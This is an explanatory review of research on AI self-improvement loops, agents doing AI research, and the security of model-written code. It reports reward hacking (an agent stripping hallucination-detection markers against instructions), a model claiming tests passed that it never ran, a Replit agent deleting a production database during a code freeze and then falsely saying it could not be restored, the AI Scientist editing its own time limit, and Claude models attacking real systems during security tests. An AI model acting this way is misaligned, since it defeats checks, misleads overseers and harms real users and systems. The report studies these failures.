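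The agent's most unusual method is to write a small program and insert it into the network as a new layer, which doubleAI calls a code layer. Gradient descent keeps training the rest of the network, including how much it relies on the new layer. The agent also builds its own diagnostic tools, including the phantom gradient, which measures what the network needs but its existing parts don't supply.

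The clearest result comes from CLRS-Text, a set of problems in which a model must carry out classical algorithms, such as sorting. A network trained in the normal way solved problems of the sizes it had seen but did poorly on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. For example, it might sort lists of 8 and 16 numbers but often fail on lists of 12. Code layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%.

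A program suits this problem because it applies the same rule to a list of any length, whereas gradient descent may produce shortcuts that work only for the lengths in the training data. The gain will therefore probably be smaller on tasks that nobody can reduce to a short rule, which include most of what language models do. The agent may also have supplied part of the algorithm, in which case the network did not have to learn that part.

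In another experiment, doubleAI compared adding code layers during training with building the same layers in from the start, and found that the timing mattered. An agent that wrote only the initial design would therefore miss some of the benefit.

In the experiment closest to self-modification, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent on itself. It used a code layer that read its own hidden states, and its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%. Together the contests have only a few dozen problems, so the gain is a handful of problems. The result also comes from a single model, and doubleAI calls its results early signs.

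### Agents that work on the next model

Leading AI companies already use agents for much of the work of building new models. An agent may write part of a training program, watch a training run for problems or analyse an experiment. This work doesn't change the model the agent runs on, but it can affect the next one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents succeed at research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

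In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users.

An agent that monitors a run mostly has to read logs and notice when something goes wrong. Inference code has to be correct, run fast on many GPUs, and fit into a large existing codebase. On public benchmarks, models also do badly at writing fast parallel code and at changing large projects, so the low rate is not surprising. The low rate matters for self-improvement because faster inference would let a company run more agents on the same hardware.

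### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI agent classified tasks from January to July as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the rate. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear. The reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases are unlikely to be typical, since they probably include much of the work that is hardest to check. The agent that classifies the results may also miss some of the mistakes that the agent doing the task missed. If OpenAI used the same method in November, its newer figures have the same weaknesses.

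A bigger problem for the trend is that researchers changed which tasks they delegated. For example, if agents always succeed at 70% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, their overall success rate is 25% when 10 of every 100 delegated tasks are monitoring. If researchers learn what agents are good at and make monitoring 50 of every 100 tasks, the rate rises to 45%, even though the agents are no better. This 20-point increase is almost as large as the one OpenAI reported.

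There is some evidence of a shift in this direction. Agents did more of every kind of research activity between January and August, and OpenAI singles out the increases in technical help and monitoring runs as notable. However, researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes some of this effect, but it puts a three-hour monitoring job in the same group as a three-hour coding job.

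A changing mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because models also improved a lot on fixed sets of tasks over the same months. Researchers could measure the trend better by giving each new agent the same sample of old research tasks, or at least by reporting results separately for each type of work.

In the six months before the September report, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The share completed without help is therefore the more relevant figure for unsupervised self-modification.

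Usage figures are easier to collect but are a weaker measure of progress. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Some of that work may have been wasted. The Rundown AI notes that researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

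### Whether the work speeds up progress

Agents could do a large share of the tasks at an AI company without speeding up its progress much, if people or computing power remained the bottleneck. METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. In an eleven-week assessment from August to October 2026, its staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

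Using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

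The share of the speed-up due to AI is harder to estimate, but METR guesses about 80%. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help, since 20% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But METR had no similar company working without AI to compare it with, and it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

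Outsiders also cannot examine much of the evidence. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

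The estimate also applies mainly to well-specified tasks. Models could be improving twice as fast at these but more slowly at work with unclear goals. Even so, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's own measure shows that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they take people, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

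### Which model makes the next change

Improvements can build on each other only if the changed model makes the later changes. The experiments differ in whether it does, and in how much people control.

| Route | Who sets the goal | Who checks the result | Does the changed model make the next change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weight edits | Researchers | A separate program tests the edit, but the model decides whether to submit it | No, each session starts from the original weights |
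| SEAL | Researchers | An automatic training process rewards useful updates | Yes, but within a training process that people designed |
| PostTrainBench | The benchmark's designers | The benchmark's tests | No, the agent trains a separate, smaller model |
| doubleAI's agent working on itself | Researchers | Scores on mathematics contests | doubleAI's reported gain does not test this |
| Research on the next model | People at the company | People and agents | Yes, when the company gives the new model to its researchers |

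Fan and colleagues suggest letting an edited model run the next session on itself. Their results don't predict what would happen. An edit that helps a model finish its answers might make it a slightly better editor, because a session requires long reasoning, but it could equally have side effects that appear only in that kind of work.

AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones, with people involved throughout. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI's researchers were asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. They said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These recollections from interviews don't establish how much of the newer model's improvement came from Codex. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which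 results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

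## Whether self-improvement gains are real and whether they compound

A self-improving agent usually keeps a change because a test score went up, but scores can go up by luck. Suppose a model proposes 100 edits to its scaffold and 20 of them help. A test that accepts 80% of the good edits and 10% of the bad ones will accept 16 good edits and 8 bad ones. A third of the accepted edits are bad, even though the test is fairly accurate, because the model proposed four times as many bad edits as good ones. If only 5 of the 100 edits helped, the same test would accept 4 good edits and 9 or 10 bad ones.

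Luck also inflates the score of the best agent in a search. Suppose a search produces 80 equally good agents, each with a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. Their scores will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 7.1 percentage points

Suppose 80 agents each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, and each is tested on 50 tasks. The highest of the 80 scores is typically about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so the best agent will score about 67% by luck. On 50 new tasks, it would probably score around 50%. If the agents were tested on 500 tasks instead, the best score would be only about 55%. Luck could not have taken the Darwin Gödel Machine from 20% to 50%, but it could easily produce the gains of a few points that many newer systems report.

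### Scores that rise while accuracy stays flat

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured both effects. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small, fixed set of questions.

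In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was a single sentence. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task.

The loops' own scores overstated their progress, especially when selection used few questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. When a newer model started from an already good instruction, scores in loops with 16 questions rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

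These experiments changed instructions rather than code. Coding agents might be more prone to the problem because their results vary more between attempts. In their audit of research on recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues describe a system called Athanor, whose developers retested 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores.

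Testing the starting and final versions on a small set of questions not used in the search can correct bias in the reported gain, but it does not improve the agent. Hu and Tang removed the average bias with just 64 such questions, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

### Stricter rules for keeping a change

Requiring stronger evidence before keeping a change did not help in these experiments. One rule chose the best rewrite on half of the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, runs with this rule ended 1.6 points below runs that kept any apparent improvement, a difference that could be chance. On sorting questions, a standard significance test lowered scores by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another, because it rejected too many useful rewrites.

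Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a rule with a formal guarantee, called REUSE. Standard corrections can allow for picking the best of several candidates and for testing over many rounds. They do not allow for a model that sees its scores and fits its next proposals to the same test tasks. REUSE therefore tells the model only which candidate it accepted, if any. The model can learn about the test tasks only through this list of decisions, and REUSE divides the permitted error among all the lists that could have arisen. Each comparison gets a share of

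α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

Here α is the permitted chance of ever accepting a false improvement, t is the round, p is the number of changes accepted so far, K is the number of candidates per round, and C counts combinations, as before. With α at 5% and eight candidates, each comparison in the first round is allowed an error chance of about 0.16%. By round 10, after two accepted changes, that limit falls to about two in a billion. On a 50-task benchmark, a new agent could meet it only by solving about 30 tasks that the old one failed, without failing any that the old one solved.

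Sun and colleagues tested REUSE where data were plentiful. A small Qwen model adjusted a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land. They ran each rule for accepting changes 30 times, for 200 rounds per run, with 2,000 test examples. Always taking the candidate with the largest apparent gain led to 75 false improvements, nearly 20% of the changes accepted, while REUSE accepted no false improvements.

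Yet the two rules ended with almost the same true gain, 7.04 points for the simple rule and 7.02 for REUSE. The false improvements did little lasting harm, so the main benefit of REUSE here was a reliable record of which changes had helped. REUSE would probably matter more for scaffold edits, where one bad change can break later work.

### Five claims about self-improvement

A genuine gain in the final score does not establish what caused it or whether it would happen again. Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims that papers on self-improvement often conflate. They use "audit" to mean a test that had no influence on the choices made during development.

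| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the starting one | An audit of both on held-out tasks, with equal budgets and an independent grader |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | An audit of each version the loop keeps |
| Repeatability | Running the whole loop again produces gains again | Audits of two or more complete runs |
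| Better improver | The later improver produces better successors than the earlier one | A swap test |
| Compounding | The improver's advantage grows over time | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost |

A system can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a loop might reliably end with a better agent even though the agent gets worse in some rounds.

Gains within a single run can mislead. Suppose an agent gains 3 points in round one and 6 points in round five. Its improver may have got better, or the agent may have reached a state that was easier to improve. More data of the same kind cannot separate the two explanations, because each improver works only on the agent from its own round. A swap test therefore starts the round-one and round-five improvers from the same system, with the same budget.

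A comparison of two improvers can also be unfair if they start from different agents with equal scores. Chen and colleagues imagine agents A and B that both score zero. Any improver would raise A's score by 10 points and B's by 80, perhaps because B has one simple fault. If the earlier improver gets A and the later one gets B, the later one looks 70 points better even though the two improvers are equally good.

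Many studies, including the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, compare a complete run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed. This is a useful test of whether changing the improver helps over a run. But the two runs soon contain different agents, so the comparison doesn't establish that the later improver would produce better results than the original if both started from the same agent.

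### What published studies report

Chen and colleagues then counted how often researchers provide this evidence. They found 114 studies, up to mid-October 2026, that ran and evaluated a self-improvement loop. Of these, 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Held-out tasks | 54 of 90 (60%) |
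| A comparison given the same budget as the loop | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Audits of two or more complete runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Audits across rounds, among studies claiming accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| A swap test with matched budgets, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison. The most common problem was that the comparison addressed a different question.

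The true figures for held-out tasks and repeated runs are probably worse. An AI assistant did much of the initial classification. A person independently classified a random sample, and a third reader sided with the person over the AI in 174 of their 177 disagreements. In that sample, only 45% of the studies on recursive self-improvement used held-out tasks and 14% audited repeated runs, though these percentages are rough because the sample had only 22 such studies. The census also covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant.

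The gains may be real even where evidence is missing. Repeating a run can take days and cost thousands of dollars, and a paper that claims only a better agent does not need a swap test. Still, 24 of the 114 studies reported development gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an audit. Most of the others did not report results in a way that would have revealed this problem.

The four matched swap tests gave mostly positive results. For STOP, the early self-improving optimiser, the later improver did better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a clearer gain in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. Their system changes its training data, scaffold and weights, and revises the policy that decides which of these to change next. They gave two copies of the same system different improvers. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.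 This is direct evidence that the updated improver is better, though only on programming and science questions with checkable answers.

### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most thorough tests, AIDE², which was built at the company Weco AI. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for machine learning, difficult optimisation problems and agent scaffolds. The agent receives a public score for each attempt, then submits one solution per task. A separate program scores that solution on private data, and the agent's grade is its average private score.

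In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the best version so far. The rewrite replaces that version if it gets a higher grade. Every version has the same spending limit on each task, so none can raise its grade by spending more.

The private grades prevent the research agent from tuning its solutions to the data used to grade it. Luck still affects which result is selected, because the outer loop keeps the highest of many noisy grades.

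Over the eight days of the main run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed changes. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four changes.

The number of accepted changes is weak evidence by itself. Chen and colleagues calculate how many a loop would accept if every proposal were exactly as good as the starting agent and the scores differed only by luck. The second score has a one-in-two chance of being the highest so far, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. With 99 proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

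1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.2

The three AIDE² runs accepted an average of 4.3 changes. This is not evidence that the changes were useless, since real proposals are often harmful and the calculation assumes independent errors. But evidence for AIDE² has to come from tests outside the loop.

Srikanth and colleagues ran those tests on four external benchmarks, comparing the starting agent, the version accepted at step 47, the final version from step 85, and the engineers' agent.

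| Benchmark | Work tested | Tasks | Better of the two new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimisation problems from programming contests | 10 | Step 85 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 22 | Step 47 |
| FML-Bench | Changes to research codebases | 18 | Step 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | Improving a physics-based weather model | 1 | Step 47 |

Both new versions beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and the final version matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four. This is strong evidence that the loop produced a better agent. The weather result is particularly interesting because the loop's practice problems included nothing like it, although it comes from three runs of a single task.

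The evidence that gains accumulate is mixed, because the final version did worse than the step-47 version on two of the four benchmarks. The external tests used only agents from the main run, so the further runs are evidence that the loop can raise its own score again, but not that the resulting agents do better on other tests.

The changes are mostly sensible engineering. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its entire history into each prompt. The final version alternates between several strategies and reads short summaries instead, which made its typical prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter on the external benchmarks. It also has a rule to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck, but the rule never changed the agent's choice.

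Another change repaired a scoring program that abandoned all of a task's test cases if one failed. Repairing the fault is better than exploiting it, but the repair may have raised the grade without improving the agent's research, which is another reason to give more weight to the external benchmarks.

### The discovered agent as an improver

During the main run, the research agent improved, but the engineers' agent, which wrote all the proposals, stayed the same. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted agent becomes the one that the next round edits. The main run does not meet the stricter definition, which requires the agent making the improvements to get better itself.

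Srikanth and colleagues then ran a swap test, which they call the ignition test. The engineers' agent and the step-47 version each acted as improver in three runs of 50 steps, all starting from the step-47 version. The average final grade was 0.782 with the engineers' agent as improver and 0.780 with the step-47 version. The step-47 version reached its final range after about 20 steps instead of 40, but individual runs varied too much to show a clear difference. The researchers call the test inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive.

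Being good at research tasks gave no obvious advantage in improving research agents, even though the two jobs are closely related. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) interpret the result the same way in their survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, and warn against assuming that an agent that is better at tasks is also better at improving agents. However, the discovered agent did about as well as the one that created it, so the rewrites had not obviously damaged its ability to do the job.

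### Raising the score without doing the job

A self-improvement loop can also select for reward hacking. Retesting an agent usually exposes a lucky score, but it can miss reward hacking, which can produce the same false score every time.

Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce one kind of hallucination. With a very long prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its result as ordinary text. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. To detect this, the scaffold added special markers to its record of each real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

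Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly solving the hallucination problem. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications, by removing the markers from the scaffold despite instructions not to change them. It continued to hallucinate, but the detector could not catch the hallucinations without the markers.

The agents could not see the checking code while editing themselves. When Zhang and colleagues left that code visible, reward hacking was more common. Hiding a check therefore helps, but it is not enough if the agent can edit the records the check depends on.

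An agent can also exploit a test without changing the test's code. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics project in which each change had to pass several tests before the system kept it. The robot had to reach a target, and the test counted anything within a certain distance as success. The robot learned to stop exactly at that distance, and after 123 rounds it had never completed the task.

Held-out tasks do not catch inflated scores if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the one used in development. In one study, a model judging its own answers went from accepting 72% of them to accepting 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. If a self-improvement loop raises a judge's overestimate by 20 points and the final grader shares half of that bias, the final result will still be 10 points too high on average.

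In AIDE², the rate of reward hacking fell, although the loop did not measure it. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up GPU kernels, a kind of task the loop had not used. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put each kernel into a complete training program to measure how much of the speed-up remained. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, they counted reward hacking in 55% of cases for the starting agent, 39% for the step-47 version and 32% for the final version, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent.

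The drop from 55% to 32% is about nine cases, so it is probably real, but its size is hard to measure precisely. The final version's advantage over the engineers' agent is only about three cases. The measure may also count honest mistakes, since a kernel can be fast in isolation and slow in a larger program even when the agent did not try to exploit the test.

Private grades plausibly explain the drop. An agent that overfitted its solutions to the public score would have done worse on the private data, so the loop would have tended to reject it. In the hallucination experiment, by contrast, the loop directly rewarded removing the markers. Srikanth and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the final version's prompts also include a reminder that a private test will decide the score.

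### New levels and new games

A real gain may help only on a narrow range of tasks. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far gains extend by having agents improve at one game and then moving them to progressively less familiar tasks. Its six games tested exploration, reasoning and planning. Of the three methods used, one revised written notes, one also revised tools and scaffold code, and the third, Hyperagents, can edit its whole codebase, including the improver.

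The three methods and six games make 18 combinations.

| Test after self-improvement | Combinations that gained |
|---|---|
| New levels of the same game, same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder levels of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that needs the same main skill | 9 of 18 |
| A game that needs a different main skill (Hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

Gains became less common as the tasks became less familiar, although the last row can't be compared directly with the others because it covers a single method. Some gains were large. In the combat game, Hyperagents raised its score on harder levels from 0.233 to 1.314. The agent it produced in that game also did slightly better in the farming game than an agent that had practised farming.

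Transfer sometimes worked in only one direction. All three methods did better at a minesweeper-like game after practising a game called Hero, but did worse at Hero after practising the minesweeper-like game. Agents also scored lower in 8 of the 18 combinations when they returned to a level they had played earlier. A few of these changes may be due to chance, since some games had only five test tasks.

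In the main experiment, none of the changes that survived to the end affected the improver, even though Hyperagents allows edits to it. In a smaller experiment on the combat game, Xu and colleagues applied Hyperagents to an existing scaffold and explicitly allowed changes to the improver. Between 20% and 45% of the surviving changes then affected it. With DeepSeek as the model, the agent scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the improver stayed fixed. The difference is promising, but it comes from one game and is not a swap test.

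### Useful gains that do not compound

A loop can be worth running even if its improver never gets better. Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed improver can still produce a better system, cumulative gains and repeatable results, and that "many useful systems are of this kind". AIDE², for example, took eight days to produce an agent at least as good as one that took engineers two years, although it benefited from that earlier work because the engineers' agent wrote the proposals. The ignition test was inconclusive, but that matters little to someone who just wants a better research agent.

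Compounding matters more for predictions that AI progress will keep accelerating. Srikanth and colleagues start from the observation that each further research advance tends to require more spending than the last. An improver that doesn't itself get better faces the same problem once it has found the easy changes. To overcome it, the improver would have to get better faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

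Tan and colleagues came closest to testing whether gains compound when they continued their comparison. After five rounds, the total gain was 26.2 points with the updated improver and 20.7 with the original, so the updated improver's lead had grown from 2.3 points to 5.5. But Liu and colleagues note that the gain per round declined with both improvers, and that the resources used to update the improver are counted separately.

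Gains can shrink even while an improver is still getting better, because any system has less room to improve as it approaches a perfect score. To demonstrate compounding, researchers would have to repeat the swap test with several generations of improvers and find that each generation's advantage was larger than the previous one's.

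## Security flaws and side effects of running model-written programs

A search for a better agent can run hundreds of model-written programs that no person has read. A program can pass every test and still delete the wrong file or accept input that lets an attacker control the machine. Using model-written code for ordinary tasks carries the same risk, because users often check only whether the result looks right.

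### What a command can reach

Suppose an agent writes a script to publish a company's monthly sales totals on a web page, and the scaffold runs it under the same account as the agent. Unless something restricts the script, it can do whatever that account can do, such as reading stored passwords or deleting a database. A mistake is enough to cause damage. For example, if a clean-up command deletes everything in a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the variable is empty, the command may start deleting from the top of the disk.

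The script needs a charting library, so the agent installs a package, a bundle of code from a public registry. A package can run its own code during installation, with the agent's permissions.

The script may then start further processes, which normally inherit those permissions too. If a script mistakenly starts two copies of itself and each copy does the same, the tenth round adds 1,024 processes, and the computer could slow to a halt.

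A mistake in a program with network access can affect other people's computers. A script that retries a failed request without pausing can overload another company's service, and a test that uses the real customer list can email those customers.

A process, such as a web server that the agent started in the background, can also keep running after the task is finished. Stopping the original script doesn't always stop the processes it started. If the server needs no password, the sales figures stay exposed until someone notices.

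### Working code with security flaws

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often working code is also secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, calls it the newest security benchmark. Wu, Ge and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages and removed the code around each one. Agents had to rewrite the missing function, the whole file or a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether attacks on it succeeded.

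Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score.

In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports archives of YAML files, a text format for structured data. The default reader in its YAML library creates any program object that a file specifies, which can let an attacker run code. Kimi wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. Its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's restricted reader instead and passed both sets.

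These rates come from tasks where programmers had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured public cases with large fixes in large projects. They therefore do not show that three quarters of ordinary model-written programs are insecure. Some agents also seem to have remembered the original projects' code. Security experts who read 120 failed attempts found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced that code, including its flaw. This contamination may have lowered scores here, although contamination can raise them on bug-fixing benchmarks.

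The agents did best on memory safety, which covers mistakes such as reading past the end of a list. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts at these tasks produced code that worked and was secure. The rate was 2.4% where the program had to refuse to fetch certain network addresses, and 0.7% where it had to withhold private data. A careful programmer routinely checks the length of a list, but may not be able to tell from the code alone which data are private.

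Wu and colleagues also repeated the tasks with one added sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

When the request mentioned security, the secure share of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs rose from about 28% to 53%, and its code worked about as often as before. The model could therefore avoid many of these flaws when reminded. But scores stayed very low on withholding data and refusing addresses. A general request for security leaves out the same facts as the original instructions, so specific rules about who may see which data would probably help more.

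In an older benchmark, BaxBench, models write small web back ends, the parts of websites that run on the server. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) extended it with 40 new back ends and attacks written by GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model tested, wrote working code for 81% of the original tasks and code that was both working and secure for 60%. On the new tasks it scored 83% and 36%.

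More thorough attacks may explain part of that drop. When von Arx and colleagues ran both sets of attacks on the same programs, the new attacks exposed more than twice as many insecure programs as the expert-written ones. A manual review of 71 new attacks found only one unsound. All these security scores are upper limits, because a program may have a flaw that the tests don't cover.

The security company Endor Labs found a similar gap with real projects. In April 2026, the highest scores on its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* were 84.9% for working code and 24% for secure code.

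An agent's own tools can have these flaws too. *YUL* (2026), a paper on the software that coding agents install, points out that agents read untrusted text and act on it. If an agent stores a file-import tool like Kimi's, anyone who can get a file into the agent's input can attack every later run that uses the tool.

### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes name packages that do not exist. Usually the installation fails, the scaffold passes the error to the model, and the model tries something else. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code, and the agent gets no error to alert it to the mistake. This attack is called slopsquatting.

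Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the packages mentioned, 3.6% to 5.0% did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers mentioned at least one of these nonexistent packages. The rates were about the same as those of commercial models in 2024. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

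Invented packages are hard to count accurately, partly because the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. The correct Python statement `import cv2`, for example, loads a package called `opencv-python`, so a search for a package named `cv2` would wrongly count it as invented. Churilov's earlier figures were higher partly because of errors like this. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that counting Python's built-in modules as invented packages had inflated some estimates by up to 9.4 percentage points.

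Few of the invented names become dangerous, because people register few of them. Churilov found that about 1% had been registered within six months. If 3% of answers contain an invented name and 1% of those names get registered, about 3 answers in 10,000 would point to a package that a stranger has since created, and many of these packages are harmless. The risk could be higher if attackers choose the names that models repeat most often. At least 23 of the names had already hosted malware that the registries removed, and someone registered another with malware after Churilov's experiment.

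A user can also introduce the false name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports a test in which a user asked for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package that did not exist, and 16 of 17 models went along with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

Looking package names up in the registry is an imperfect defence. Djire and colleagues gave eight small open models package information from the registries, and the models invented names less often in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. A scaffold can instead check automatically that each package exists before installing it, but a package that an attacker has registered would pass this check.

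A check on installation commands can also miss packages added another way. *YUL* notes that agents often type a version number directly into the manifest, the file that lists a project's packages. It describes a tool that checks the manifest before the agent runs any installation command, mainly to block outdated versions, which may have known security flaws.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets users create and run software online. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should make no changes, but it deleted the production database, which held the application's live data.

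The agent then told Lemkin that it could not restore the data, according to Fortune (2025). This was false. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". The Stack points out that Replit had already documented that a rollback also reverses database changes.

When Lemkin asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reports. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can generate a plausible explanation without access to what caused its earlier output.

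Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent had been working on a version still in development but could delete data from the live one, which he said "should never be possible". Replit began to separate development and live databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most because it does not depend on the agent following an instruction.

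### A script that relaunched itself

The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in 2024, generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its developers described several side effects of the code it wrote in the original paper. In one run, an experiment's script relaunched itself, and the number of Python processes grew until a person stopped them. In another, the system saved a copy of its work after every update to a model and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

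Some experiments also ran past their time limit. The system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

The developers attributed these problems to the system's minimal sandboxing. The first two look like ordinary programming errors. The third is a common way to fix a timeout, and the developers did not report telling the system to leave the limit unchanged. Still, a limit does not reliably restrict a program that can edit it. The AI Scientist has since been developed further, and Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the work appeared in *Nature* in March 2026.

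### Tests connected to the real internet

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what each model did:

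- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It concluded that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
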